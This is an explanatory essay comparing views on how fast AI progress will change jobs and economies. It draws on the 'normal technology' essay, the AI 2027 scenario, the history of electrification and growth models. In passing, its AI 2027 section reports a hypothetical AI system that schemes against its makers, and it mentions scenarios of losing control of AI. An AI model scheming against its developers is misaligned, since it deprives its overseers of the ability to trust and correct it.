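# The pace of AI progress and the pace of its social and economic effects

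## The question and the people who disagree about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved very fast in the 2020s, while jobs, economic output and institutions have changed much more slowly. Most people who study AI accept some version of this contrast but draw different conclusions from it. Some take the slow change outside the laboratories as a sign that warnings about AI are overstated. Others expect the delay to end abruptly. Still others think the pace of economic change has little bearing on the dangers that worry them most.

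People disagree partly because they are looking at different things. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Capability can rise steeply in a year when hardly any firms change how they work.

### From a new model to a changed firm

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that gave the debate much of its vocabulary. They use *invention* to mean the development of new AI methods and *innovation* to mean the making of products from those methods. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the spread of use through an economy, including the reorganisation this requires.

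In software, invention happens when a company trains a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce text and computer code. Programmers cannot do much with the bare model, so the next stage, innovation, is to build a coding assistant around it that opens a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. Adoption happens when a software firm buys the assistant for its staff. The firm's programmers then type less, but it still holds the same planning meetings and sells the same product to the same customers. Diffusion in the full sense comes when the firm reorganizes around the assistant, perhaps by hiring fewer people to write code and more to specify and check it, and when thousands of other firms do the same.

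Narayanan used nearly the same example in July 2026, in a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning that he posted as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He called the reorganising stage "adaptation", said that it takes decades, and judged that it had not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. One reason is that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. People still have to find out what the customer needs and understand the finished program well enough to take responsibility for it.

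In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 post on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. This makes the model available, but its diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what.

The stages also affect each other. Steve Newman, who compares the rival views in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, stresses that inventors often need to learn things they can learn only from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes injure people. If most AI progress resembles that of self-driving cars, slow diffusion will slow invention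 too, but if it resembles AlphaZero's, laboratories can advance quickly regardless of what happens in the rest of the economy.

### Two kinds of warning

Some people warn that AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk by the educational technology critic Audrey Watters (2026), quotes Joseph Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

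Other people warn of abrupt economic disruption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models this possibility. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and the workers it displaces must look for jobs in other occupations. Speed matters a great deal, because a labour market can adjust over twenty years to job losses that would overwhelm it in two. The paper works through modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

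Commentators often conflate the pace of AI progress with the pace of its social and economic effects. In a July 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan described technology leaders who look at rising capability charts and predict mass unemployment, the end of money and a threat to humanity's existence. He called these worries valid but thought that many bottlenecks stand between rising capabilities and any of these outcomes.

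But the two warnings depend on different events. AI cannot cause mass unemployment until a great many employers use it, so employment statistics are directly relevant to warnings of disruption. A catastrophe might happen if just one laboratory lost control of one system, or one group used a model to design a weapon, and employment statistics provide very little evidence about either risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the subjects separately. Their economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. Their safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving *alignment*, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations. They wrote in their guide that a reader can coherently accept one argument and doubt the other.

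### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, by which they mean that it belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, as a prediction and as advice. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their median expectation is that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, though they attach no probabilities to this prediction. They do not try to describe what comes afterwards. They write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

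The two authors expect slow social and economic effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence about whether they are right. They therefore found it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 to some disappointment. Most of the obstacles they list lie outside AI labs. Firms have to connect AI to their existing systems, professions have to make available the knowledge that practitioners carry in their heads, and lawmakers have to revise rules that forbid some uses.

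Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test because no single model release can disprove it, and they concede that many readers find it close to a tautology. The view gets its content from rejecting *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability, which they think is an incoherent idea as people usually frame it. They argue that human power over the world comes mostly from learning and tools and only a little from biology, and that better AI is another tool that raises the abilities of the people who use it.

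In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework is right "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. His example was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does AI research well enough that each generation speeds up the making of the next. He then distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, which people tend to treat as one achievement, and argued that none of them implies any of the others. Even if an AI system had designed its own successor, clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, would still be needed before anyone could say that the system had cured a disease.

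Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed a little. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan described it as achievable in the lab and argued that it would not immediately put people out of work. The change is partly a matter of definition, because he counts an automated search through small design changes as a weak form of self-improvement. Even so, the argument now depends more on obstacles outside the lab than it did in 2025.

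### The fast-change view

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published two weeks before the Princeton essay, presents the opposite view in a month-by-month scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. The team expects the effect of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

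The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to do AI research. A "progress multiplier" measures how much they speed up its progress on algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time experiments take to run. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It reaches 4 in March, when AI surpasses the best human coders, then 10 in June and about 50 in September. By December 2027, the company has AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

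The scenario includes bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each at thirty times human speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times faster because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. In June, that research goes ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster because the supply of computing power still grows at its ordinary rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues still expect research to accelerate enormously as the systems take over the rest of the researchers' work.

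The scenario includes both kinds of warning, but at different times. By late 2026, AI has thrown the market for junior programmers into turmoil, though it has also created new jobs. The wider shock begins in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker to the public. By September, when businesses have had that model for about two months, the company's newest and more capable internal system is willing to scheme against its makers. Government statistics in this scenario would show little unusual until very late.

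When the team published, it considered the year in the title the most likely. Its median estimates were somewhat later, as it explained in a note added in November 2025.

The AI Futures Project team replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The team accepts that cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, but argues that the boldest users set the pace. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military, and the companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. Because a teenager learns to drive in a few months, the team attributes the decades of road testing for self-driving cars to the amount of data present systems need, and it sees no reason why that need should stay fixed. It expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. It also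 denies relying on any sudden jump, since a smooth curve can still be very steep.

The reply is most convincing about work that people do entirely on computers inside an AI company, where few of the usual barriers apply. It is weaker on what happens next. The team accepts that factories are harder, but suggests that superintelligent AI could help clear such barriers, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could ever have that sort of power, so this part of the reply assumes the point in dispute.

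### What the two teams agree on

Members of both teams met in 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find few. Late that year they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had drafted. Its central concept is *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. This includes learning, adapting to new situations and working without supervision.

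Both teams say that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. When it takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. When it takes over part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not explosively. Industries hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them.

Both teams agree that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Such a system would by definition be better than people at switching to new tasks, so displaced workers could no longer rely on moving to new work, as they usually have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives that soon, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect it to. They argue that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its surroundings, and that developers can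 reach it only through long interaction with the real world. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it is more likely than not to arrive within the decade. They add that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives, especially if the transition is drawn out.

Both teams believe that AI will matter at least as much as the internet and that its spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous. Their predictions for the rest of the 2020s also overlap heavily.

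Newman reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge and not skimp on safety. The joint essay leaves the prediction in dispute but shows some common ground on the choice, at least for the systems of 2025.

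### Economists, and a critic of the word "normal"

Many economists expect AI to advance substantially without raising economic growth much. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a survey in which economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, with systems independently doing tasks that take skilled people days. Their median forecast for US growth through 2030 was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent rate. Even assuming extremely rapid progress by 2030, economists and AI experts forecast annual growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, according to a survey summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). But they also expected a loss of roughly 10 million jobs.

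Charles Jones, an economist who studies long-run growth, has a similar view. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he accepts that capabilities will keep rising very quickly but expects only a modest addition to growth in the medium term, because the steps that AI has not sped up hold back the rest. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. He is also one of the economists who modelled the extreme scenario for 2030.

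Watters objects to calling AI normal, arguing that the label places AI in a story where science and technology always move towards "progress" and the public can only adjust. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America, and wants people to ask who holds power over AI and to remember that they can refuse it. In the same talk, Watters also criticises those who predict extinction, arguing that they exaggerate what AI can do and leave human beings with no say.

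The criticism applies more to the word "normal" than to the essay itself. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, and they have said that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. But they assume that AI will spread through most of the economy, and Watters is right that this is partly a political choice.

### Why slow effects do not settle the matter

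Suppose the software firm employs as many people two years after buying the coding assistant as it did before. Anyone who predicted that the assistant would have replaced the staff by then was wrong. The unchanged headcount is little evidence for or against the prediction that AI will replace them once it can also decide what to build and vouch for the result, because AI can't yet do those things. And the firm's headcount, then or later, is almost no evidence about whether the model's developer will lose control of a later system.

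So the slow effects of a fast-moving technology do not by themselves show that warnings are mistaken. A warning may be about what happens when the delay ends, or about a harm that does not require wide adoption. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give both kinds of warning, and they agreed in the joint essay that AI's effects would look normal for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that AI can do harm without wide use, because they hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Evidence that effects are slow does not establish this claim about where risks arise, which needs its own evidence.

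The AI Futures Project compares the situation with early March 2020, when some observers extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and others expected little change because the world seldom changes quickly. The second group reasoned sensibly from experience but was badly wrong. The team admits that it could as easily have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. We can therefore learn from the comparison that a quiet period can precede an abrupt change, but not how likely such a change is with AI.

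Quiet years do not support the warnings either. A warning that is compatible with any number of quiet years gains no credibility from them, and whoever issues it should explain what would end the delay and how people could see that coming. Some critics ask a question that economic data could never answer. The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but its author cares instead about whether AI might transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

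Delay does count against forecasts that left no room for it. Yascha Mounk, who conducted the Persuasion interview, recalled a 2017 meeting with somebody who is now very famous in Silicon Valley. This person pointed out of the window at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Mounk observed that nine years later California's housing crisis was as bad as ever.

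## What earlier technologies show about delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, partly because the effects of earlier technologies took that long. In slides based on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan illustrates the reorganising stage with the electrification of factories. Economists have used the same example since 1990 to explain how a clearly useful technology can exist for a generation before national productivity rises.

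### Electric motors in old factories and new ones

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached 25 percent in 1909, just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

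David built on *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which used engineers' reports from the time to describe what happened inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop all the machines in a room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

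The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with one or a few large motors and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing the engine could not save much, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Some factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent but saved less than 1 percent of total costs.

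The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others. With the shafts gone, cranes could carry materials anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same machinery, space and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, and sellers of electrical equipment joined the discussion, so the figures may be too high. But a locomotive manufacturer's superintendent said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power.

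Engineers knew what electricity could do about twenty years before the effect appeared in national figures. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay mainly to the factories that already existed. An owner with a serviceable building full of shafts and belts would have lost money by scrapping it. The price that utilities charged for power also didn't fall substantially until after about 1914 to 1917, once large regional power stations had displaced factories' own generators.

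In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants and could design them around unit drive from the start. David and Wright measure the result as *total factor productivity*, the output that an industry gets from a given combination of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

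Electricity was probably not the only cause. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices in about a decade. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. British factories also electrified quickly between the wars, but their productivity growth rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year.

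Ristuccia and Solomou use electricity's record in the early twentieth century to dispute what many economists expect, that any *general-purpose technology* will raise productivity growth for a long time. Economists use this term for technologies, such as electricity, that spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

David was responding to a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), a review of a book about American manufacturing, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this puzzle the Solow paradox.

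According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, computers rose from almost none of American firms' equipment investment in 1975 to more than 27 percent in 1996, while productivity growth stayed low by historical standards. Triplett (1999) reviewed several explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. One is that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up a small share of the country's capital stock. Firms can invest heavily in computers and still own relatively few because they replace them every few years.

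David's explanation was delay, and productivity growth later rose, as he had suggested it might. Output per hour in American business had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, but it grew at close to twice that rate from about 1995 to 2004. Part of the improvement came in the industries that made computers and chips, and part in industries such as retailing, where firms had reorganised around computers.

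David published the comparison with electricity before productivity growth picked up, which is the strongest evidence for it. But the faster growth lasted only about a decade. In 2003 David and Wright saw signs of a future phase of faster growth from information technology, but within a few years growth had slowed again. A new technology can permanently raise output per hour while speeding up its growth only temporarily. Manufacturing's surge in the 1920s also faded, with total factor productivity growing slightly under 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937, though the Depression makes those years hard to interpret.

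### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer another explanation, based on how statisticians measure productivity. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and organize its data. This work is an investment, like a new building, but official statistics mostly omit its value while still counting the hours people spend on it. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than it would if that value were counted. It rises later, as the firm benefits from improvements that were never recorded as investment. The economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after the shape of its graph.

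Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who work 4,000 hours a week and produce goods worth $400,000, or $100 an hour. The firm buys an AI system and moves ten workers from production to reorganising the business around it. By the second year some of the new procedures work, so five of the ten return to production, and each production worker produces 10 percent more than before. In the third year everyone is back in production, and each worker produces 25 percent more than at the start.

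| Year | Workers producing goods | Weekly output | Measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $400,000 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 90 | $360,000 | $90.00 |
| 2 | 95 | $418,000 | $104.50 |
| 3 | 100 | $500,000 | $125.00 |

In the first year, measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although nobody has become worse at the job. If statisticians valued the reorganisation at the $40,000 a week that the ten workers would otherwise have produced, they would record no fall. The official figures later overstate the gain, showing a 39 percent rise from the first year to the third when the firm is 25 percent more productive than it was at the start.

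But a second firm whose ten workers spent their time on a system that never worked would also report $90 an hour in the first year. An economist who saw only that figure could not tell which firm was investing wisely, and the same is true of a whole economy.

Electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. In the figures that Devine reprints, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12 percent from 1909 to 1919 and by 72 percent over the next ten years, so slow growth, not a fall, came before the fast growth. Output per unit of capital did fall, by about half between 1879 and 1919, and it regained about half of the loss in the 1920s. But more than half of that fall had happened by 1899, when hardly any factory machinery ran on electricity, so the cost of adopting electric motors can't explain most of it.

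### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. It also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend this research to 31 technologies and 139 countries. Records of when a technology first arrived in a country are often poor, so they infer the date from how its use grew. Use tends to grow quickly soon after arrival and more slowly later, so the bend in a country's growth curve indicates when the technology arrived. They find an average lag of 41 years. Averages for individual technologies include 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet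 and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

Some recent technologies have spread slowly. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. Lags also vary widely between countries. For electricity, the lag was 19 years or less in a tenth of countries and 71 years or more in another tenth. Once these technologies arrive, developing economies use them, on average, about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although they have caught up on mobile networks.

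The lags have almost certainly shortened, but the figures probably overstate the change. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, so solar power's lag includes decades of development that 4G's leaves out. For 4G, they also count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. And because the data end in 2023, no technology launched in 2009 could show a lag of forty years.

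These lags also leave out the delay that matters most in the dispute about AI. They run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and firms do most of their reorganising after that. Electric motors reached American factories almost as soon as power was on sale, but productivity didn't surge until nearly four decades later. The instant availability of a new AI model is therefore little guide to when it will raise output.

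### How well the comparison fits AI

David warned in *Computer and Dynamo* that the comparison between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken very literally. He still thought it useful, and in a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, he answered sceptics who believed that electrification and computerisation had little in common. Applying the comparison to AI stretches it further.

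Forecasts for AI based on earlier technologies depend on the starting date and the technology chosen for comparison. Electricity took about forty years to go from Edison's first sales to the surge of the 1920s. If AI takes as long from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its surge will come in the early 2060s. Someone could instead start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and allow the 22 years that passed between the invention of the personal computer in 1973 and the faster growth of 1995. That gives 2034, almost thirty years earlier.

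The cases are also few, and researchers chose them because they succeeded. Fink and colleagues study only major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely, so their results show how long successful technologies took to spread but not how likely a new one is to succeed. Adding more general-purpose technologies may not help, since economists disagree about which technologies qualify. Some lists include lasers, the waterwheel and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the concept is getting out of hand.

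AI also starts with an advantage over electricity, because people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, whereas electrification required power stations, wires, motors and eventually new buildings. AI therefore avoids the part of electricity's delay that came from expensive power. But electrification was also slow because owners were reluctant to scrap working factories, and firms today are equally reluctant to replace their old software, contracts and job descriptions.

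New firms have no older systems to replace, and Japan's experience suggests that this can speed adoption. According to David and Wright, Japan had electrified its factories more completely than the United States by 1930, although it depended entirely on borrowed technology. Many small Japanese workshops had never used steam and went straight from hand tools to small electric motors. But Japan could also copy methods that American engineers had spent decades working out. Nobody has yet worked out the equivalent methods for AI, so today's firms have to develop them, as the American factories did.

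Perhaps the most important difference is that AI may help with its own installation. An electric motor could not redraw a factory's floor plan, but a coding assistant can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and draft the training manual. This should shorten the technical part of the work. Such help would have made less difference to the other changes that accompanied electrification, such as new regulation of utilities, new hiring practices and more secondary schooling, because people had to agree to them and some depended on legislation.

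Narayanan and Kapoor think these differences give them little reason to change their view. In his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan uses the internet as another precedent. Most office work now goes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning. Over a few decades, it destroyed some professions and helped people in most others, but had only a small effect on productivity. He predicts that most office work will eventually go through generative AI too, and that this will also take decades, partly because "adoption happens at human speed".

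Kokotajlo and his colleagues can accept nearly all of this history, since they expect AI to behave like earlier technologies until around the arrival of strong AGI. People had to work out how to use every earlier technology, but strong AGI would not need them to. On their reading, the past is a good guide only to the next few years. Historical evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because no earlier technology resembled strong AGI.

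The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2025) sees a different reason for concern in the same history. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, he asks whether institutions will adapt fast enough to new technology, and answers that in the past "they usually did, but slowly". He compares them with species, which can adapt if their environment doesn't change too fast. Slow adaptation is therefore reassuring only if technology changes slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Mokyr thinks technological change is speeding up and doubts that institutions will always adapt in time.

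Believers in the J-curve can excuse any absence of results by describing every disappointing year as part of the dip. This weakness matters now because AI's effect on national productivity is still hard to make out. Electrification suggests two ways to test the claim. By 1901, long before the national figures moved, manufacturers were reporting gains of 20 or 30 percent from individual factories, so anyone who thinks AI is following the same path should be able to point to reorganised firms with gains of that size. They should also name a year by which national productivity must have risen, and concede that the explanation was wrong if it has not.

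## What economic theory says about the delay

No machine has ever been able to do everything a worker can. Economists can still model one using growth theory, which explains why countries get richer. In the standard models, such a machine could end the delay abruptly. Whether this is likely depends on assumptions that economists can state exactly, so they can dispute each one separately.

### How much is double-digit growth?

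Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. The economists Moll and Imas doubt such figures. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they advise people to ask first how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years, and then work out the growth rate that implies.

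Incomes double in fifteen years if they grow by 4.7 percent a year. If they grow by 16.6 percent a year, they increase tenfold in fifteen years and a hundredfold in thirty. Average US income has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to a graph in Conversable Economist. At that rate, incomes rise by 35 percent in fifteen years.

A delay means that growth must be faster later to reach the same income by the same date. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, income must then grow about 6 percent a year for ten years to double within the 15 years, or almost 25 percent a year to rise tenfold.

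Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related claim. They find 4 or 5 percent more reasonable, and even that would be enormous. They nonetheless think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun.

### Why the textbook allows an explosion

In Robert Solow's model of growth, the usual textbook one, workers and machines produce output together, and each extra machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same. With typical figures, doubling the machines raises output by only about a quarter, but twice as many machines need repair and replacement. Growth from investment alone therefore eventually stops.

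If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, doubling the machines doubles output. Growth then depends on how much the economy invests and how much its machines produce:

growth rate = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − share of machines that wear out

Suppose a country invests 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy grows by about 3 percent a year. If AI and robots become so cheap that a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. Growth does not slow, because the supply of workers no longer limits output.

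More elaborate models give similar results. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) reports a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within twenty years raises growth to about 18 percent a year, while wages fall by about 85 percent.

Moll and Imas accept this logic but say it yields double-digit growth only if five assumptions all hold. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever is automated. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

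Listing conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent conditions with a 60 percent chance each would all hold only 8 percent of the time. But these five are connected, because an AI system able to run a laboratory and a factory would help satisfy several at once. The research condition may also be unnecessary. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theoretical models and found that using AI to produce goods and services typically speeds up growth, and using it to produce knowledge speeds it up further.

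### Adoption across the whole economy

A simple model shows why fast automation requires more than capable AI. Effective automation, the share of work that AI really does, equals the share of tasks AI can do multiplied by the share of those tasks for which people have adopted it. Adoption usually follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S: it rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. In symbols, with *t* for the year,

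effective automation = *c*(*t*) × 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

where *c* is the share of tasks AI can do, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The figures below are invented, with *m* at ten years and *k* at 0.4. The last column repeats the calculation for AI that can do 90 percent of tasks from the start.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | Adoption | Effective automation | If AI could do 90% at once |
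|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 80% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 15 | 90% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

In year 5, a huge advance in capability would have made almost no difference, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. But effective automation rises from 10 to 45 percent over the next five years, although AI barely improves. An economist looking at the data in year 5 could easily mistake the flat part of the curve for a lasting limit.

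The model's most doubtful assumption is that capability and adoption are independent. If better AI helped firms adopt it, moving the midpoint of adoption from year 10 to year 5, effective automation in year 5 would be 40 percent.

### Weak links

Even if AI spreads quickly through the work it is good at, the rest of the work may still hold output back. Charles Jones calls a step that nobody has sped up a *weak link*. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* is that computers invert matrices (a routine operation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Computing power has risen about a hundred-million-fold, yet American economic growth has stayed near 2 percent.

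How much weak links matter depends on how easily people can replace one product with another. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a Korea Times column by an Oxford academic, estimates that total output would rise by "only 20 percent" if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies. That figure is right under one assumption but too high under others.

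In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each produce one unit, with 20 in the sectors AI improves and 80 elsewhere. If AI doubles output per worker in the improved sectors, but people need the products in fixed proportions, like cars and tyres, the extra output is useless by itself. To benefit, the economy has to move about nine workers from the improved sectors to the others, which raises total output to 11 percent above its original level.

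If people instead always spend a fifth of their income on the improved sectors, nobody changes jobs. The 20 workers produce twice as much and sell it at half the price relative to everything else. Because buyers value each extra unit less, total output is worth 2^0.2 times as much as before, a rise of 15 percent.

The column's 20 percent is right if the products are perfect substitutes and no workers move. The economy then produces 40 units in the improved sectors and 80 in the others, and buyers value all of them equally. If workers could move too, they would all move to the improved sectors and output would double.

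The differences become much larger when AI raises productivity a thousandfold:

| How products combine | Productivity doubles in a fifth of the economy | Productivity rises 1,000-fold in a fifth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 11% more output | 25% more |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | 13% more | 54% more |
| Fixed spending shares (elasticity of 1) | 15% more | about 4 times as much |
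| Perfect substitutes, no workers move | 20% more | about 200 times as much |

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how far buyers switch from one product to another when relative prices change. If it is below 1, the work that AI doesn't improve limits output however good AI becomes, but there is no such limit if it is above 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model, but note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the number that matters most if AI becomes extremely productive remains uncertain.

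The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more of the economy. With fixed proportions, making a fifth of all work effortless raises output by a quarter, making half effortless doubles it, and making nine-tenths effortless raises it tenfold. This is why Jones says growth will accelerate only after people have automated the vast majority of the weak links.

Weak links also affect prices. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as ever, but the players' wages have to keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive. So the quartet gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This *Baumol effect* shifts spending towards whatever is hard to improve. Farming, by contrast, shrank as a share of the economy because it became so productive. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence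 and Economic Growth* (2019) and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Technology can sometimes get around a weak link without speeding it up. Coey (2025) points out that most people now hear string quartets on recordings, which Baumol acknowledged are close substitutes for a concert. A good AI tutor might replace some of the teaching that economists usually list among the hard cases, though software can't replace a house. Moll and Imas think several kinds of weak link will last, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, which people value partly because another person provides them.

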